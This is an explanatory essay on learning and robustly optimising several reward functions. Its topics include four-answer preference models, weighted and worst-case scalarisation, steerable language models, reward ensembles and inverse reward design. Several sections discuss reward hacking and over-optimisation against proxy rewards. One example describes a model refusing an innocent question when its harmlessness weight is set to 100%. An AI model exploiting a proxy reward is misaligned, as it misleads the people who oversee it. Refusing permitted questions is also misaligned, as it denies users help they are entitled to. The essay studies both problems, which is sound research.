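
Studies of human choice that Drago and colleagues cite suggest that people would use the fourth answer for roughly the right reason. Amos Tversky and Eldar Shafir found in 1992 that people put off a decision more often when the options conflict. Miguel Costa-Gomes and colleagues found in 2022 that people who could defer chose more consistently than people who had to choose. But Ravi Dhar found in 1997 that people also defer when two options are about equally attractive, so a single "can't decide" button would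 mix ties with conflicts.

### Four answers from one formula

To predict the expert's answer, the *multi-objective Bradley-Terry model* computes the difference between the two options' returns on each objective and turns these differences into a score for each answer.

| Answer | Score |
|---|---|
| Better | Half the sum of the differences |
| Worse | Minus half the sum of the differences |
| Equal | α |
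| Incomparable | γ × spread + β |

The spread measures how unevenly the differences fall across the objectives. It is the square root of the sum of the differences' squared distances from their average. The *conflict sensitivity* γ sets how strongly an uneven comparison pushes the expert towards "incomparable". The numbers α and β set her general readiness to answer "equal" and "incomparable", respectively. The probability of an answer is the exponential of its score, divided by the sum of all four exponentials. With one objective and only the first two answers, this is the ordinary Bradley-Terry model.

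Suppose γ is 0.5, α is 0.1 and β is −0.5, and the expert compares Fast with Careful. Fast is 4 ahead on speed and 4 behind on care, so the differences sum to 0 and their spread is √32, or 5.66. "Incomparable" scores 0.5 × 5.66 − 0.5 = 2.33, while "better" and "worse" score 0 and "equal" scores 0.1. The exponentials are 10.26, 1, 1 and 1.11, so "incomparable" has a probability of 77 per cent.

| Comparison | Better | Worse | Equal | Incomparable |
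|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast with Careful | 7% | 7% | 8% | 77% |
| Careful with Fast-minus | 16% | 6% | 10% | 68% |
| Fast with Fast-minus | 39% | 14% | 26% | 20% |

The most likely answer in each row is the one the dispatcher would give, and no single score could produce this pattern. The last row is the least decisive because Fast is only 1 point better than Fast-minus.

In the middle row, "better" is nearly three times as likely as "worse" because Careful's scores add up to 4 and Fast-minus's add up to 3. This lean towards the higher total is an assumption of the model and not part of the dispatcher's preferences, since a dispatcher with no exchange rate between speed and care has no reason to lean either way.

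This makes the units matter. Multiplying every speed score by ten leaves the dispatcher's preferences unchanged, but the model would then predict that she calls Fast better than Careful 95 per cent of the time. Fitting finds the units that best match the labels, so the designer doesn't choose them by hand. But the fitted rewards contain an exchange rate, which comes from how often the expert answers "better" rather than "worse" when she gives one of those answers.

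The conflict sensitivity, γ, also has to lie in the right range. Suppose one plan is 10 points faster than another and 1 point more careful. It is better on both counts, but by very uneven amounts, so with γ at 1, "incomparable" scores 5.9 and "better" scores 5.5. With γ at 0.5, "incomparable" drops to 2.7. Drago and colleagues show that a setting exists where "better" always outscores "incomparable" for a plan ahead on everything and large conflicts are still recognised, but only with two or three objectives.

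### Why the labels are harder to fit

Developers like a loss to be *convex*, or roughly bowl-shaped, because an algorithm that keeps moving downhill on it cannot get stuck above the lowest point. The loss for an ordinary Bradley-Terry score is convex in the difference between the two options. Drago and colleagues prove that with two or more objectives, no model of the four answers has a convex loss if it makes each answer the most likely one in the extreme case that calls for it, such as "equal" when the differences are all zero.

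To see why, suppose the expert in the courier example has labelled a pair "incomparable", and the learner is considering three possibilities for how the pair differs in speed and care.

| Differences | Probability of "incomparable" | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 4 and −4 | 77% | 0.26 |
| 0 and 0 | 16% | 1.81 |
| −4 and 4 | 77% | 0.26 |

If a loss is convex, its value halfway between two points is at most the average of its values at those points. Here that average is 0.26, but the loss at the halfway point is 1.81, so a region of higher loss separates two equally good explanations. The label shows that speed and care conflict, but not which plan is faster. A learner that starts on the wrong side of this region may have to pass through it to correct itself when other labels show that it was wrong.

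If the learner finds the best overall fit, the guaranteed limit on the gap between its predicted answers and the expert's true ones shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons, so four times as many comparisons halve it. A learner that stops at a fit that is only locally best gets a weaker guarantee, with an extra term that no amount of data removes. This term grows with the share of "incomparable" answers, so the guarantee is weakest for the experts the method is meant for. Drago and colleagues offer a procedure that finds the best overall fit for two objectives by solving many convex problems, but they leave the case of three objectives open.

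The difficulty may be milder in practice. In *Multi-Dimensional Reward Learning from Preference Feedback*, a master's thesis that preceded the paper, Bianconi fitted a similar model ten times to 44,850 labelled pairs from a small simulated grid. The final losses were close together, between 5,201.8 and 5,204.7, though all ten runs could have stopped at the same imperfect fit.

Bianconi also tried to restore convexity by giving "incomparable" a constant score. The resulting model favours that answer whenever two options have similar totals, whether the options conflict or are identical, and it cannot include "equal" as an answer. It fitted badly to labels produced by the full model, and Bianconi left it out of the thesis's later experiments.

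### What the labels leave open

Even a perfect fit does not determine the rewards. The formula depends only on the sum of the differences and on γ multiplied by their spread. A learner can therefore quadruple γ and shrink every gap between speed and care to a quarter, or do the reverse, without changing any prediction, as long as each plan's total stays fixed. These three columns of speed and care scores all predict the same answers.

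| Plan | True scores, γ = 0.5 | γ = 2 | γ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 4, 0 | 2.5, 1.5 | 6, −2 |
| Fast-minus | 3, 0 | 1.88, 1.13 | 4.5, −1.5 |
| Careful | 0, 4 | 1.5, 2.5 | −2, 6 |
| Middle | 1.5, 1.5 | 1.5, 1.5 | 1.5, 1.5 |

When γ is too high, real conflicts disappear, so Fast now beats Middle even though the dispatcher had not ranked the two. A γ that is too low creates false conflicts. Fast-minus then seems more careful than Fast, so a designer who discards only beaten plans would keep it, although the dispatcher prefers Fast. Missing a real conflict is usually the safer mistake, and Drago and colleagues prove their guarantees for a γ at least as high as the expert's.

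With two objectives, the only other ambiguity is which reward is which. Someone can usually settle that by looking at them.

With three or more objectives, the ambiguity is much worse. Suppose the dispatcher also cares about cost, and a plan is 1 point worse than another on cost but 2 points better on both speed and care. The differences sum to 3 and their spread is √6. A plan that is 3 points better on one objective and equal on the others has the same sum and spread, so the model predicts the same answers for both. A learner can therefore fit every label perfectly with rewards that make the first plan look like a pure improvement, even though it costs more. Such a learner has rotated the three rewards around the line on which all three are equal. Infinitely many sets of rewards fit equally well, one for each angle of rotation, so the learned "speed" may be a blend of speed, care and cost.

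Some of this ambiguity comes from the model's formula, which measures how uneven the differences are but ignores which of them are negative. A dispatcher who followed her preferences exactly would call the pure improvement better and the costlier plan incomparable, so her answers would distinguish the two. The theorem about utility sets also implies that her exact preferences over all gambles determine the set, up to harmless changes. Drago and colleagues nevertheless conjecture that four answers can identify only a limited number of objectives, whatever the model.

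### What survives the ambiguity

None of these changes alters a plan's total across the objectives, so an agent trained on the sum of the learned rewards is trained on the right sum. This doesn't help the dispatcher much, because the sum is a single utility function. It trades speed for care at the rate implied by her leanings, even though she has said that Fast and Careful are incomparable.

A designer who wants several policies needs to know whether each is *Pareto optimal*, meaning that no other policy does better on one objective without doing worse on another. With two objectives and a γ that is not too low, a policy that is best for some positive weighting of the learned rewards is Pareto optimal for the true ones. However, some Pareto optimal policies may not be best for any such weighting. If γ is four times too high, as in the second column of the table, putting all the weight on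 the learned speed reward gives speed a true weight of only 62.5 per cent, so the designer may never find a policy for someone who cares almost only about speed.

With three objectives, the guarantee covers weightings that are close to equal, such as 50, 30 and 20 per cent, but not 80, 10 and 10. For less equal weightings, another policy might beat the chosen one on all three objectives, but by no more than a quarter of the widest range of any objective. With more than three objectives, only the near-equal weightings have any guarantee.

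All of this assumes the designer knows how many objectives there are. Drago and colleagues consider this assumption reasonable, because an engineer can list the relevant criteria and explain them to the expert. A designer who doesn't know the number could fit models with different numbers of rewards and see which best predicts held-out comparisons. Computing the smallest number of utility functions that reproduces a given incomplete ranking is hard in general.

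The paper illustrates the theory with an experiment in which an agent moves around a grid of 25 cells. The agent earns rewards for reaching a target in one corner and for staying near the top row, and loses reward for going near obstacles. In each of ten runs, a simulated expert labelled 5,000 pairs of trajectories using the same model that the learner then fitted. The learner was also given the expert's true γ. With two objectives, it recovered the target reward almost exactly and the top-row reward up to a shift. With three, it mixed part of the obstacle penalty into the other two rewards, as expected from the rotations. Because the expert was simulated, the experiment does not test whether people answer as the formula predicts.

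If the engineer has already listed the criteria, it may be simpler to ask the expert about each one. Some developers of language models collect separate comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness, which removes the rotations because each reward has its own labels. This is more work for the expert, who must be able to judge each criterion separately. The four-answer question seems most useful when she can see that two options conflict but cannot easily divide her judgement into separate criteria.

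Developers might instead try to extract the objectives from an ordinary reward model. In *Probing Preference Representations*, Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether such models encode six qualities of an answer, including harmlessness, helpfulness and correctness. They froze each reward model and trained a small classifier to read one quality at a time from its internal representation. On the easier version of the test, classifiers trained on UltraRM, a model with 13 billion parameters, were 74.5 per cent accurate for helpfulness but only 54.5 per cent for harmlessness, where guessing would get about half right. For another model, with 8 billion parameters, accuracy was 71.1 per cent for helpfulness and 90.9 per cent for harmlessness. Huo and colleagues conclude that reward models often do poorly at capturing several qualities at once. Even a successful classifier shows only that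 the information is present, and the model's score may not depend on it.

### Training on a list of rewards

*Multi-objective reinforcement learning* lets a designer use several rewards without first committing to one way of combining them. After each step the agent receives a list of numbers, one per objective, so each policy has a list of expected returns.

*A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) calls the usual hand-tuning of a single reward semi-blind, because the engineer tries only a few ways of adding up the objectives and may settle on one far from the best. In two studies, researchers trained a controller to engage a clutch both quickly and smoothly. The first study got acceptable results with a single reward, but the second found better controllers by trying several ways of combining the two aims.

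Separate rewards also make an agent's choices easier to examine. Suppose a robot breaks a vase. With one reward, it can report only that swerving would have lowered the expected return by 3.451. With several, it can report that swerving would have saved the vase but raised the chance of bumping into the dog by 0.5 per cent. The owner can then see whether the robot misjudged the risk to the dog or gave that risk too much weight.

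Designers who know the user's utility function in advance need only one policy, as Hayes (2022) notes in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning & Planning for the Expected Scalarised Returns*. If they don't know it, they can prepare for many possible weightings, most directly by picking a set of them and training one policy for each to maximize the weighted sum of the rewards.

Another method takes less computation. It trains one model per objective and averages their parameters. If a user wants 70 per cent speed and 30 per cent care, the designer weights the speed model's parameters by 0.7 and the care model's by 0.3. This can fail badly if the models store the same skill differently. Suppose a network multiplies its input by a and then by b. One model has a = b = 1 and the other has a = b = −1. Both return the input unchanged, but averaging them equally gives a = b = 0, so the resulting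 model always returns zero. Developers reduce this risk by starting all the models from the same initial parameters.

The remaining option is a single policy that takes the weights as an input. For each training attempt, the designer draws new weights, gives them to the policy and rewards it by the matching weighted sum. The policy learns to respond to the weights as it does to its other inputs.

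### Why weighted sums never select Middle

All three methods use weighted sums, at least during training, so they share a limitation. The table gives the four plans' weighted scores as the weight on speed rises.

| Weight on speed | Fast | Fast-minus | Careful | Middle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 3.60 | 1.50 |
| 0.49 | 1.96 | 1.47 | 2.04 | 1.50 |
| 0.51 | 2.04 | 1.53 | 1.96 | 1.50 |
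| 0.90 | 3.60 | 2.70 | 0.40 | 1.50 |

Middle never wins, although no other plan beats it, because either Fast or Careful always scores at least 2.

The table also shows why weights are awkward controls. Raising the weight on speed from 0.10 to 0.49 changes nothing, but raising it from 0.49 to 0.51 switches the courier from Careful to Fast. Hayes and colleagues make a similar point about a power plant, where doubling the weight on output does not necessarily double the output.

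If the agent can randomise freely, the blind spot does no harm, because tossing a coin to choose between Fast and Careful beats Middle on average. But a good average may not be enough. Hayes and colleagues distinguish a commuter who wants to balance cost and comfort over many journeys from one who wants to balance them on every journey, and the two need different methods. A firm that wants each parcel to arrive reasonably fast and reasonably intact is like the second commuter.

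That firm can use a different rule for combining the rewards. *Tchebycheff scalarisation* multiplies a plan's regret on each objective by that objective's weight, and picks the plan whose largest weighted regret is smallest. With equal weights, the largest weighted regret is 2 for Fast and Careful and 1.25 for Middle, so the rule picks Middle. It still picks Middle when the weight on speed is anywhere between about 38 and 62 per cent. Like the unweighted regret rule, it needs a common scale for the objectives.

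### Steering a language model

*Which Preferences to Train On?* (Lee, Cho and Park, 2026) compares these methods on language models. The paper's own method, MAESTRO, trains one model whose prompt gives the weight of each objective, such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful." The table shows the resources needed to train for those two objectives.

| Method | Models trained | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|
| One policy per weighting | 11 | 101.94 |
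| Averaged parameters (Rewarded Soups) | 2 | 18.53 |
| Weights in the prompt (MAESTRO) | 1 | 8.95 |

Each of the eleven separate policies took about nine hours, so the steerable model cost about as much as a policy for one weighting.

It is difficult to choose which weights to train the model on. Training mostly on balanced weights worked well for harmlessness and helpfulness, but for humour and helpfulness it gave the model only a narrow range of trade-offs. Training on extreme weights restored a wider range. MAESTRO therefore shifts the mix during training towards the weights that currently earn the lowest weighted reward. The model is still given the weights that apply, so it doesn't have to find one answer that works acceptably for all of them.

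Lee and colleagues scored each method by the *hypervolume* of its results, which measures how large a region of possible outcomes they match or beat. MAESTRO had the highest hypervolume on all three pairs of objectives tested, although its lead over the best parameter-averaging method was small on humour and helpfulness. It also kept its lead when reward models not used in training scored the answers again. After training on one pair of objectives, the model could follow weights for another pair with only a change of prompt. All the scores come from reward models, though, so people might see less difference between the settings.

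One of the examples suggests how a setting can mislead. The model was asked which animals one can hunt for fun. With all its weight on helpfulness, it listed deer, ducks and others. With equal weights, it added advice about licences and local laws. With all its weight on harmlessness, it refused to answer. Someone who asks for 100 per cent harmlessness may expect a very careful answer and get none, because that objective does not penalise refusing an innocent question.

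Users may find it easier to show what they want than to express it as percentages. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (Hong, Tang and Wang, 2026) presents a reward model that takes a few example comparisons as input before it scores new answers. The model estimates how often people would choose one answer over another, such as 73 per cent of the time, and gives a degree of confidence in that estimate. A penalty in training limits the confidence when there are few examples. In one version of the formula, the ideal prediction for a pair is 67 per cent after one example and 94 per cent after sixteen.

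With more examples, the model's accuracy on RM-Bench, a standard test of reward models, rose from 60.5 to 70.8 per cent. On parts of the test where safety preferences conflict, the hypervolume grew by a modest 4 per cent. The examples serve the same purpose as the numerical weights they replace. Once the user has supplied them, the model gives each answer one score. Each example also identifies a preferred answer, so the dispatcher could not use such examples to express that Fast and Careful are incomparable.

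### Who picks the weights

Training a set of policies lets people postpone the choice between speed and care until they use the system. Hayes and colleagues see this as a main reason to train a set. In their example of a reservoir, storing more water helps farmers but raises the risk of floods, and they argue that the government should decide the balance, not the engineers who write the reward. Officials can compare the harvests and flood risks that each policy produces, which is easier than guessing what a weight will do. If they change their minds, they can switch policies without training a new one.

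The delay also lets the dispatcher choose Fast for an urgent parcel and Careful for a fragile one without settling on a general exchange rate. But the system still can't act until somebody chooses, and a preset of 50 per cent each is itself an exchange rate chosen by the designer.

Some methods try to infer the weights by asking the user to compare outcomes. This works for a person who has an exchange rate but can't put a number on it. However, it forces the dispatcher to make the choice that the fourth answer was meant to avoid. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) criticizes steerable policies for still needing users to supply their preferences, and proposes a method that doesn't ask for them. This spares the user a question she may be unable to answer, but any answer the model gives still strikes some balance, which the training method or its designer has chosen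 for her.

Users also should not be able to set every weight freely. Lee and colleagues illustrate their method with a prompt asking how to make a bomb, with 80 per cent of the weight on harmlessness, but a user could set that weight to zero. When an objective protects other people, a developer has reason to fix a minimum weight and let users choose only above it. Even when harmlessness has a high weight, a large enough gain in helpfulness can outweigh a loss in harmlessness. A separate minimum score for harmlessness would be a firmer limit.

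## Training one policy against many possible rewards

Developers often have to train a policy without adjustable weights when they are unsure which reward is right. Suppose the courier firm takes on a customer who cares only about speed or only about careful handling, and the firm thinks the two are equally likely. The obvious plan is to give the agent both rewards and their probabilities, and train it to maximise its expected return.

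Training on the average of the possible rewards, weighted by their probabilities, is the same as training on a single reward. With even odds, Fast is worth 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 0 = 2. Careful is also worth 2, and Fast-minus and Middle are worth 1.5 each. A single reward equal to half the speed score plus half the care score gives the same values. If the probability that speed is the right reward rises to 51 per cent, the agent will choose Fast every time, just as it would if that probability were 100 per cent.

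Write J_R(π) for the expected return of policy π under reward function R. For any probability distribution over reward functions,

average of J_R(π) = J_R̄(π),

where R̄ is the average reward function. The return is a sum of rewards, so it makes no difference whether we average first over the possible rewards or first over what might happen. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, prove this for language models. In their version, the distribution can also describe a population of users with different wishes, so training for the average user is training on one reward too.

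The result assumes that the agent learns nothing more about the reward before it acts. If the courier can phone the customer first, it will find out which plan she wants and score 4 either way. Without the call it expects 2, so the call is worth up to 2 points. An agent certain of the half-and-half reward would gain nothing by calling. Proposals for agents that defer to people are based on this difference.

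When the agent can't learn more, a set of rewards changes its behaviour only if the developer replaces the average with some other rule.

### Worst-case value and worst-case regret

The two usual replacements are rules from decision theory that the courier has already met, applied now to whole policies. Let S be the set of rewards that might be correct. Training for *worst-case value* looks for

max over π of min over R in S of J_R(π).

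Training for *worst-case regret* looks for

min over π of max over R in S of [max over β of J_R(β) − J_R(π)],

where β is the policy the developer would have chosen if she had known R.

As with the courier's scores, worst-case value depends on where each score's zero is. This is a particular problem for reward models, because human comparisons don't determine where zero is. Suppose two reward models fit the data equally well but disagree about two answers.

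| | Answer X | Answer Y |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2 | 0 |
| Model B | 0 | 1 |

A policy that gives X with probability p has an expected score of 2p under A and 1 − p under B. The lower of the two is highest when they are equal, at p = 1/3. Adding 10 to both of B's scores doesn't change which human choices it predicts, but B's expected score is then always above A's, so the lower score is always A's, and the best policy gives X every time. Adding 10 to A's scores instead makes the best policy give Y every time.

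Regret is 2 − 2p under A and p under B, so maximum regret is lowest at p = 2/3. Adding 10 to all of B's scores raises both the best possible score and the policy's score by 10, so regret doesn't change.

A developer can also set the zero point of every reward by measuring it relative to the same reference policy, such as the language model before reinforcement learning. The worst-case value is then the worst-case gain over that policy. Both rules still depend on how each reward is scaled. Doubling A's scores changes the first rule's result to p = 1/5 and the second's to p = 4/5.

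### A limited budget of errors

Wang and colleagues train a policy to minimize worst-case regret over a set of rewards. For each prompt, the set contains every list of answer scores whose absolute differences from the learned scores add up to at most δ. If the learned scores are (1.0, 0.8, 0.1) and δ is 1, the set includes (1.0, 1.8, 0.1) and (0.7, 1.1, 0.5). Formally, they start with distributions over rewards and limit how far each may be from the learned reward, but the averaging result lets them replace each distribution with its average scores.

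Imagine an adversary who picks the scores in the set that make a given policy look worst. Wang and colleagues prove that she can do no better than to spend the whole budget on raising one answer, and that the resulting regret is

δ + max over i of (r_i − δπ_i) − Σ π_i r_i,

where r_i is the learned score of answer i and π_i is the probability that the policy gives it. She picks the answer with the highest r_i − δπ_i, which is one that scores well but that the policy seldom gives.

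Suppose the policy always gives the first answer and the budget is 1. Then r_i − δπ_i is 0 for the first answer, 0.8 for the second and 0.1 for the third. The adversary raises the second answer's reward to 1.8, which gives the policy a regret of 0.8. If the policy instead gives the first answer 60 per cent of the time and the second 40 per cent, raising the reward of either produces a regret of 0.48, and raising the reward of the third produces 0.18. The worst-case regret is then 0.48, and no other policy has a lower one.

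In the general solution, the developer sets a threshold t and gives each answer that scores above it a probability of (r_i − t)/δ, where δ is the budget. Any probability left over goes to the best answer. With a budget of 1, the threshold is 0.4 and the three answers get probabilities of 0.6, 0.4 and 0. With a budget of 0.1, the threshold is 0.9 and the policy always gives the first answer, because an error of 0.1 cannot lift the second answer above it. The policy starts to hedge when the budget exceeds 0.2, the gap between the top two scores.

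Leftover probability arises when hedging would lose too much reward. If one answer scores 1 and three others score 0.5, a budget of 1 still leaves all the probability on the best answer, because spreading it over the other three would lose more reward than it protects.

When the policy is instead trained for worst-case value over the same set, the adversary lowers the score of whichever answer the policy gives most often. The best policy therefore gives the top few answers equal probability, however much their scores differ.

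| Budget | Probabilities under worst-case regret | Probabilities under worst-case value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100%, 0%, 0% | 100%, 0%, 0% |
| 1 | 60%, 40%, 0% | 50%, 50%, 0% |
| 2.5 | 48%, 40%, 12% | 33%, 33%, 33% |
| 10 | 37%, 35%, 28% | 33%, 33%, 33% |

If the learned scores are exactly right, then with a budget of 2.5 the regret rule's policy earns 0.81 and the worst-case value policy earns 0.63. Wang and colleagues prove that the regret rule never does worse than worst-case value when the learned scores put the answers in the right order. If the order is wrong, it can do worse. For example, if the true scores are 0.1, 0.8 and 1.0, the regret rule earns 0.49 and worst-case value still earns 0.63.

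### The rule in practice

The training algorithm samples 16 answers to each prompt instead of listing them all. It builds on GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning method that rates each answer relative to the others in its sample. Wang and colleagues add a bonus to the learned score of answers that score well but that the policy is unlikely to produce. This is a form of caution, because it stops the policy from abandoning alternatives that might turn out to be better. The main version shares the bonus among several answers. It also increases the total bonus as the policy moves away from its starting point, because the reward model becomes less reliable.

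They trained a language model with half a billion parameters for 300 updates and measured its quality with a held-out reward model. The training and held-out reward models agreed on 85.7 per cent of 5,000 pairs of answers. The table shows each method's largest improvement over the starting model, as scored by the held-out reward model.

| Training method | Peak held-out score | Training reward at that point |
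|---|---|---|
| Worst-case regret, shared bonus and growing budget | 1.43 | 2.53 |
| GRPO | 1.27 | 2.80 |
| PPO, an older standard method | 1.20 | 2.35 |
| Worst-case regret, bonus for one answer | 1.17 | 2.42 |
| Five reward models, with a penalty for disagreement | 1.00 | 2.66 |
| Five reward models, averaged | 0.94 | 2.55 |
| Worst-case value | 0.79 | 2.55 |

The simplest version of the regret rule did worse than GRPO, so the gain depends on the implementation as well as the rule. Wang and colleagues also tuned their method's settings on scores from the stronger model. A developer with only human labels could not tune as freely. The peak can be identified only afterwards, and a developer training with real users could not see the held-out curve to know when to stop.

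The poor result for worst-case value may overstate the difference between the rules. Both used the same budget information, but a budget that suits one can be too large for the other, as the row for 2.5 in the three-answer example shows.

Results also depended on the reward model. When Wang and colleagues used a larger one that agreed with the judge on 95.2 per cent of pairs, all the methods performed similarly in the end. With an untuned model that agreed on only 73.6 per cent, over-optimisation was worse and the methods differed more. A developer with a very good reward model therefore has little to gain from robust training.

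### Ensembles of reward models

In an older approach, the developer trains a small set of reward models, called an *ensemble*, and treats their disagreement as a sign of uncertainty. Thomas Coste and colleagues studied this in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023). The developer can combine the models' scores by averaging them, taking the lowest, or subtracting a multiple of their variance from the average.

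| Answer | Scores from five models | Average | Lowest | Average minus variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Odd | 5, 4, 3, 1, 0 | 2.6 | 0 | −0.84 |
| Padded | 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Averaging ranks the odd answer above the plain one, while the two cautious rules rank the plain one higher. But suppose people would rate the padded answer worst of all, and every model overrates it because the annotators' choices slightly favoured length. The models then agree completely, and all three rules pick the padded answer.

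Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues found in *Helping or Herding?* (2023) that ensembles of reward models reduced reward hacking but did not eliminate it, because all the members shared some errors. Ensembles worked better when their members came from different pretraining runs than when they differed only in their final tuning, but the members still learned from the same comparisons. Members can disagree where the data leaves them free to differ, but their disagreement can't reveal an error they all learned from the data.

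All three ways of combining the scores also give each answer one number, so the policy still trains on a single reward function. Taking the lowest score for each answer is therefore different from training for worst-case value. A courier trained on the lower of each plan's two scores always chooses Middle, while one trained for worst-case value can toss a coin between Fast and Careful.

The lowest score also depends on where zero falls on each model's scale, so Wang and colleagues shifted and rescaled every member's scores before combining them. Their ensembles still peaked at 0.94 and 1.00, below the 1.27 of ordinary GRPO. But the five members were small models trained from general-purpose text encoders, while the single model used for GRPO was already a reward model before its final tuning. The gap may therefore be due more to those members than to ensembles in general.

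### One deliberately pessimistic reward

Training five models costs more than training one, and five is still a small sample of the rewards that fit the data. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, instead search among all the rewards a model can express for one that is pessimistic about its own favourite answers. They look for the reward r that minimises

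max over π of [V_r(π) − V_r(reference)] + β × L(r),

where V_r(π) is the average score of π's answers and L(r) is the loss on the human comparisons. The first part pushes down the score of the best policy relative to the reference. The second part limits the pessimism, since a reward that marks down good answers will predict people's choices badly. A larger β leaves less room for pessimism.

Problems of this kind are often unstable to train because the policy and the reward keep changing in response to each other. Xu and colleagues simplify theirs by considering only best-of-n policies. The best such policy for a reward r picks the answer that r scores highest, so there is no separate policy to train. At each step, the procedure samples 64 answers, finds the one the reward model scores highest, lowers its score relative to the reference's answer, and checks the result against human comparisons.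 They then train a policy on the finished reward with ordinary reinforcement learning.

They tested this on summaries, using billion-parameter models. A larger language model judged how often the trained model's summary beat one written by a person.

| Reward | Win rate with a KL penalty | Win rate without one |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% | 7.2% |
| Pessimistic | 36.0% | 40.8% |

Without the penalty, the policy trained on the ordinary reward did very badly, while the one trained on the pessimistic reward did well. The pessimistic policy also moved much further from the reference, with a KL divergence of 114 compared with 9.2 for the policy trained on the ordinary reward with a penalty. Xu and colleagues conclude that the usual penalty excludes some good policies merely because they are unfamiliar.

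The improvement over standard practice is small, however, at 40.8 per cent against 40.2. The method did better on a second task, continuing film reviews in a positive tone, where a program's rating of the tone served as the true reward. It scored 98.3, while DPO, the best alternative, scored 95.0. Xu and colleagues had cut the training data for this task to about a quarter of the usual amount, which makes overrated answers more likely and caution more valuable.

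In the earlier experiment, Wang and colleagues did not use a KL penalty with any of their methods. Because the penalty makes a difference here, their results do not show whether regret training would beat ordinary training with a KL penalty.

### Every reward with the same correlation

For agents that act over many steps, Laidlaw and colleagues defined a good proxy as one that correlates with the true reward under a reference policy, and penalised the agent for moving far from that policy. In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) use this definition to build the set of all rewards whose correlation with the proxy is exactly r, and the agent maximises its worst-case return over that set. All rewards in the set have the same average and spread under the reference policy, which fixes their zero point and scale.

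The worst case has an exact formula that we can understand geometrically. Measure both rewards in standard deviations from the reference policy's average. Any reward in the set then has the form

true = r × proxy + √(1 − r²) × other,

where "other" is a quantity uncorrelated with the proxy. Suppose the new policy raises the proxy by g. The χ² divergence from the reference measures the policy's whole departure, and χ² − g² measures the part that did nothing for the proxy. The adversary can choose "other" to count fully against that part, so the worst-case gain in true reward is

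r × g − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − g²).

Suppose the correlation is 0.8 and the proxy gain is 2. If χ² is 4, the policy's whole departure from the reference policy went into raising the proxy, and the exact formula guarantees that the true reward rises by at least 1.6. The older bound from Laidlaw and colleagues guarantees a rise of only 1. If χ² is 16, the exact formula gives −0.48 and the older bound gives −0.5. The exact formula therefore helps most when the policy changes only what raises the proxy.

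Correlation under the reference policy limits rewards only in situations that policy sometimes visits. Elsewhere, the adversary can make rewards arbitrarily bad, so the agent should stay out of those situations. The algorithm has to recognise them from samples. It trains a classifier to distinguish the new policy's behaviour from the reference policy's, and uses the output to estimate how much more often the new policy takes each action in each situation. Liu and colleagues found that the older method trained its classifier too little, and that its agents still entered situations the reference policy never visited. Training the classifier for longer made this considerably less common.

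The experiments compared the methods in five simulations, with five runs each. Four concerned traffic, a pandemic, insulin treatment and watering tomatoes. In the fifth, a language model trained on scores from a 70-million-parameter model, while an 8-billion-parameter model supplied the true reward. The new method achieved higher worst-case returns and stayed competitive on the true reward. In the language task, an ensemble scored only slightly higher than the reference policy on the true reward.

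We should expect an algorithm that maximises worst-case return to do better on that measure, so the results on the true reward are more informative, and they show a smaller advantage. The reported worst cases exclude trajectories that enter unvisited situations, where the worst case has no limit. Liu and colleagues report separately how often those trajectories occur.

Someone also has to choose r, the assumed correlation between the proxy and the true reward. Liu and colleagues tried several values in each simulation and kept the one whose policy had the best worst-case return. The chosen values ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for insulin. This procedure selects a cautious policy, but it doesn't show that the true reward has the chosen correlation with the proxy.

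### A written reward as evidence

These methods build a set around a learned score or a proxy, using a measure of distance. *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Smitha Milli and colleagues, instead asks why the designer wrote the reward she did. A designer usually has particular situations in mind and chooses a reward that produces good behaviour in them. The agent should therefore treat the written reward as evidence about the intended one. A candidate for the intended reward is more likely the better it rates the behaviour that the written reward would produce in those situations:

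P(written reward | intended reward) ∝ exp(β × intended return of the resulting behaviour).

Suppose a designer plans for a town with only paved roads and gives a courier a reward of −1 per kilometre. The courier later works in a town with a 2-kilometre cobbled shortcut and a 5-kilometre paved detour. The value of cobbles made no difference to behaviour in the designer's town, so an intended reward that subtracts 10 for using cobbles fits the evidence as well as one that ignores them or adds 10.

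| Intended effect of cobbles | Return of the shortcut | Return of the detour |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | −12 | −5 |
| 0 | −2 | −5 |
| +10 | 8 | −5 |

If the three are equally likely beforehand, the shortcut averages −2 and the detour −5. An agent that maximises expected return takes the shortcut, as it would if it followed the written reward literally, so inferring the uncertainty doesn't change its choice, as the averaging result implies. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore combine the inference with risk-averse planning. The shortcut's worst case is −12 and the detour's is −5, so a courier that plans for the worst case takes the detour.

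Minimising worst-case regret is less cautious in this example. The shortcut risks a regret of 7 if the designer would have minded the cobbles, while the detour risks a regret of 13 if she would have welcomed them. An agent that can randomise minimises its worst-case regret by taking the shortcut 65 per cent of the time. The rule gives a missed opportunity as much weight as damage, which may be reasonable for a choice between two summaries but is hard to defend for fragile parcels.

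If the designer is confident that unfamiliar surfaces never help, she can correct this by removing +10 from the set. The shortcut's maximum regret is then 7 and the detour's is 3, so the agent takes the detour 70 per cent of the time. She has to make that judgement herself, because the written reward does not distinguish between the three possibilities.

### The size of the set

A worst-case guarantee holds only if the set contains the true reward. In the earlier example with learned scores of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.1, the policy with a budget of 1 gives the first answer 60 per cent of the time, and its worst-case regret over the set is 0.48. If that answer is really worth −2 because the reward model missed a dangerous error in it, the policy's actual regret is 1.68.

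A budget of 3 is large enough for the set to include the true scores, so the guarantee holds, but it weakens to a regret of at most 1.85. The policy still gives the dangerous answer 46 per cent of the time because the agent does not know which scores in the set are the true ones.

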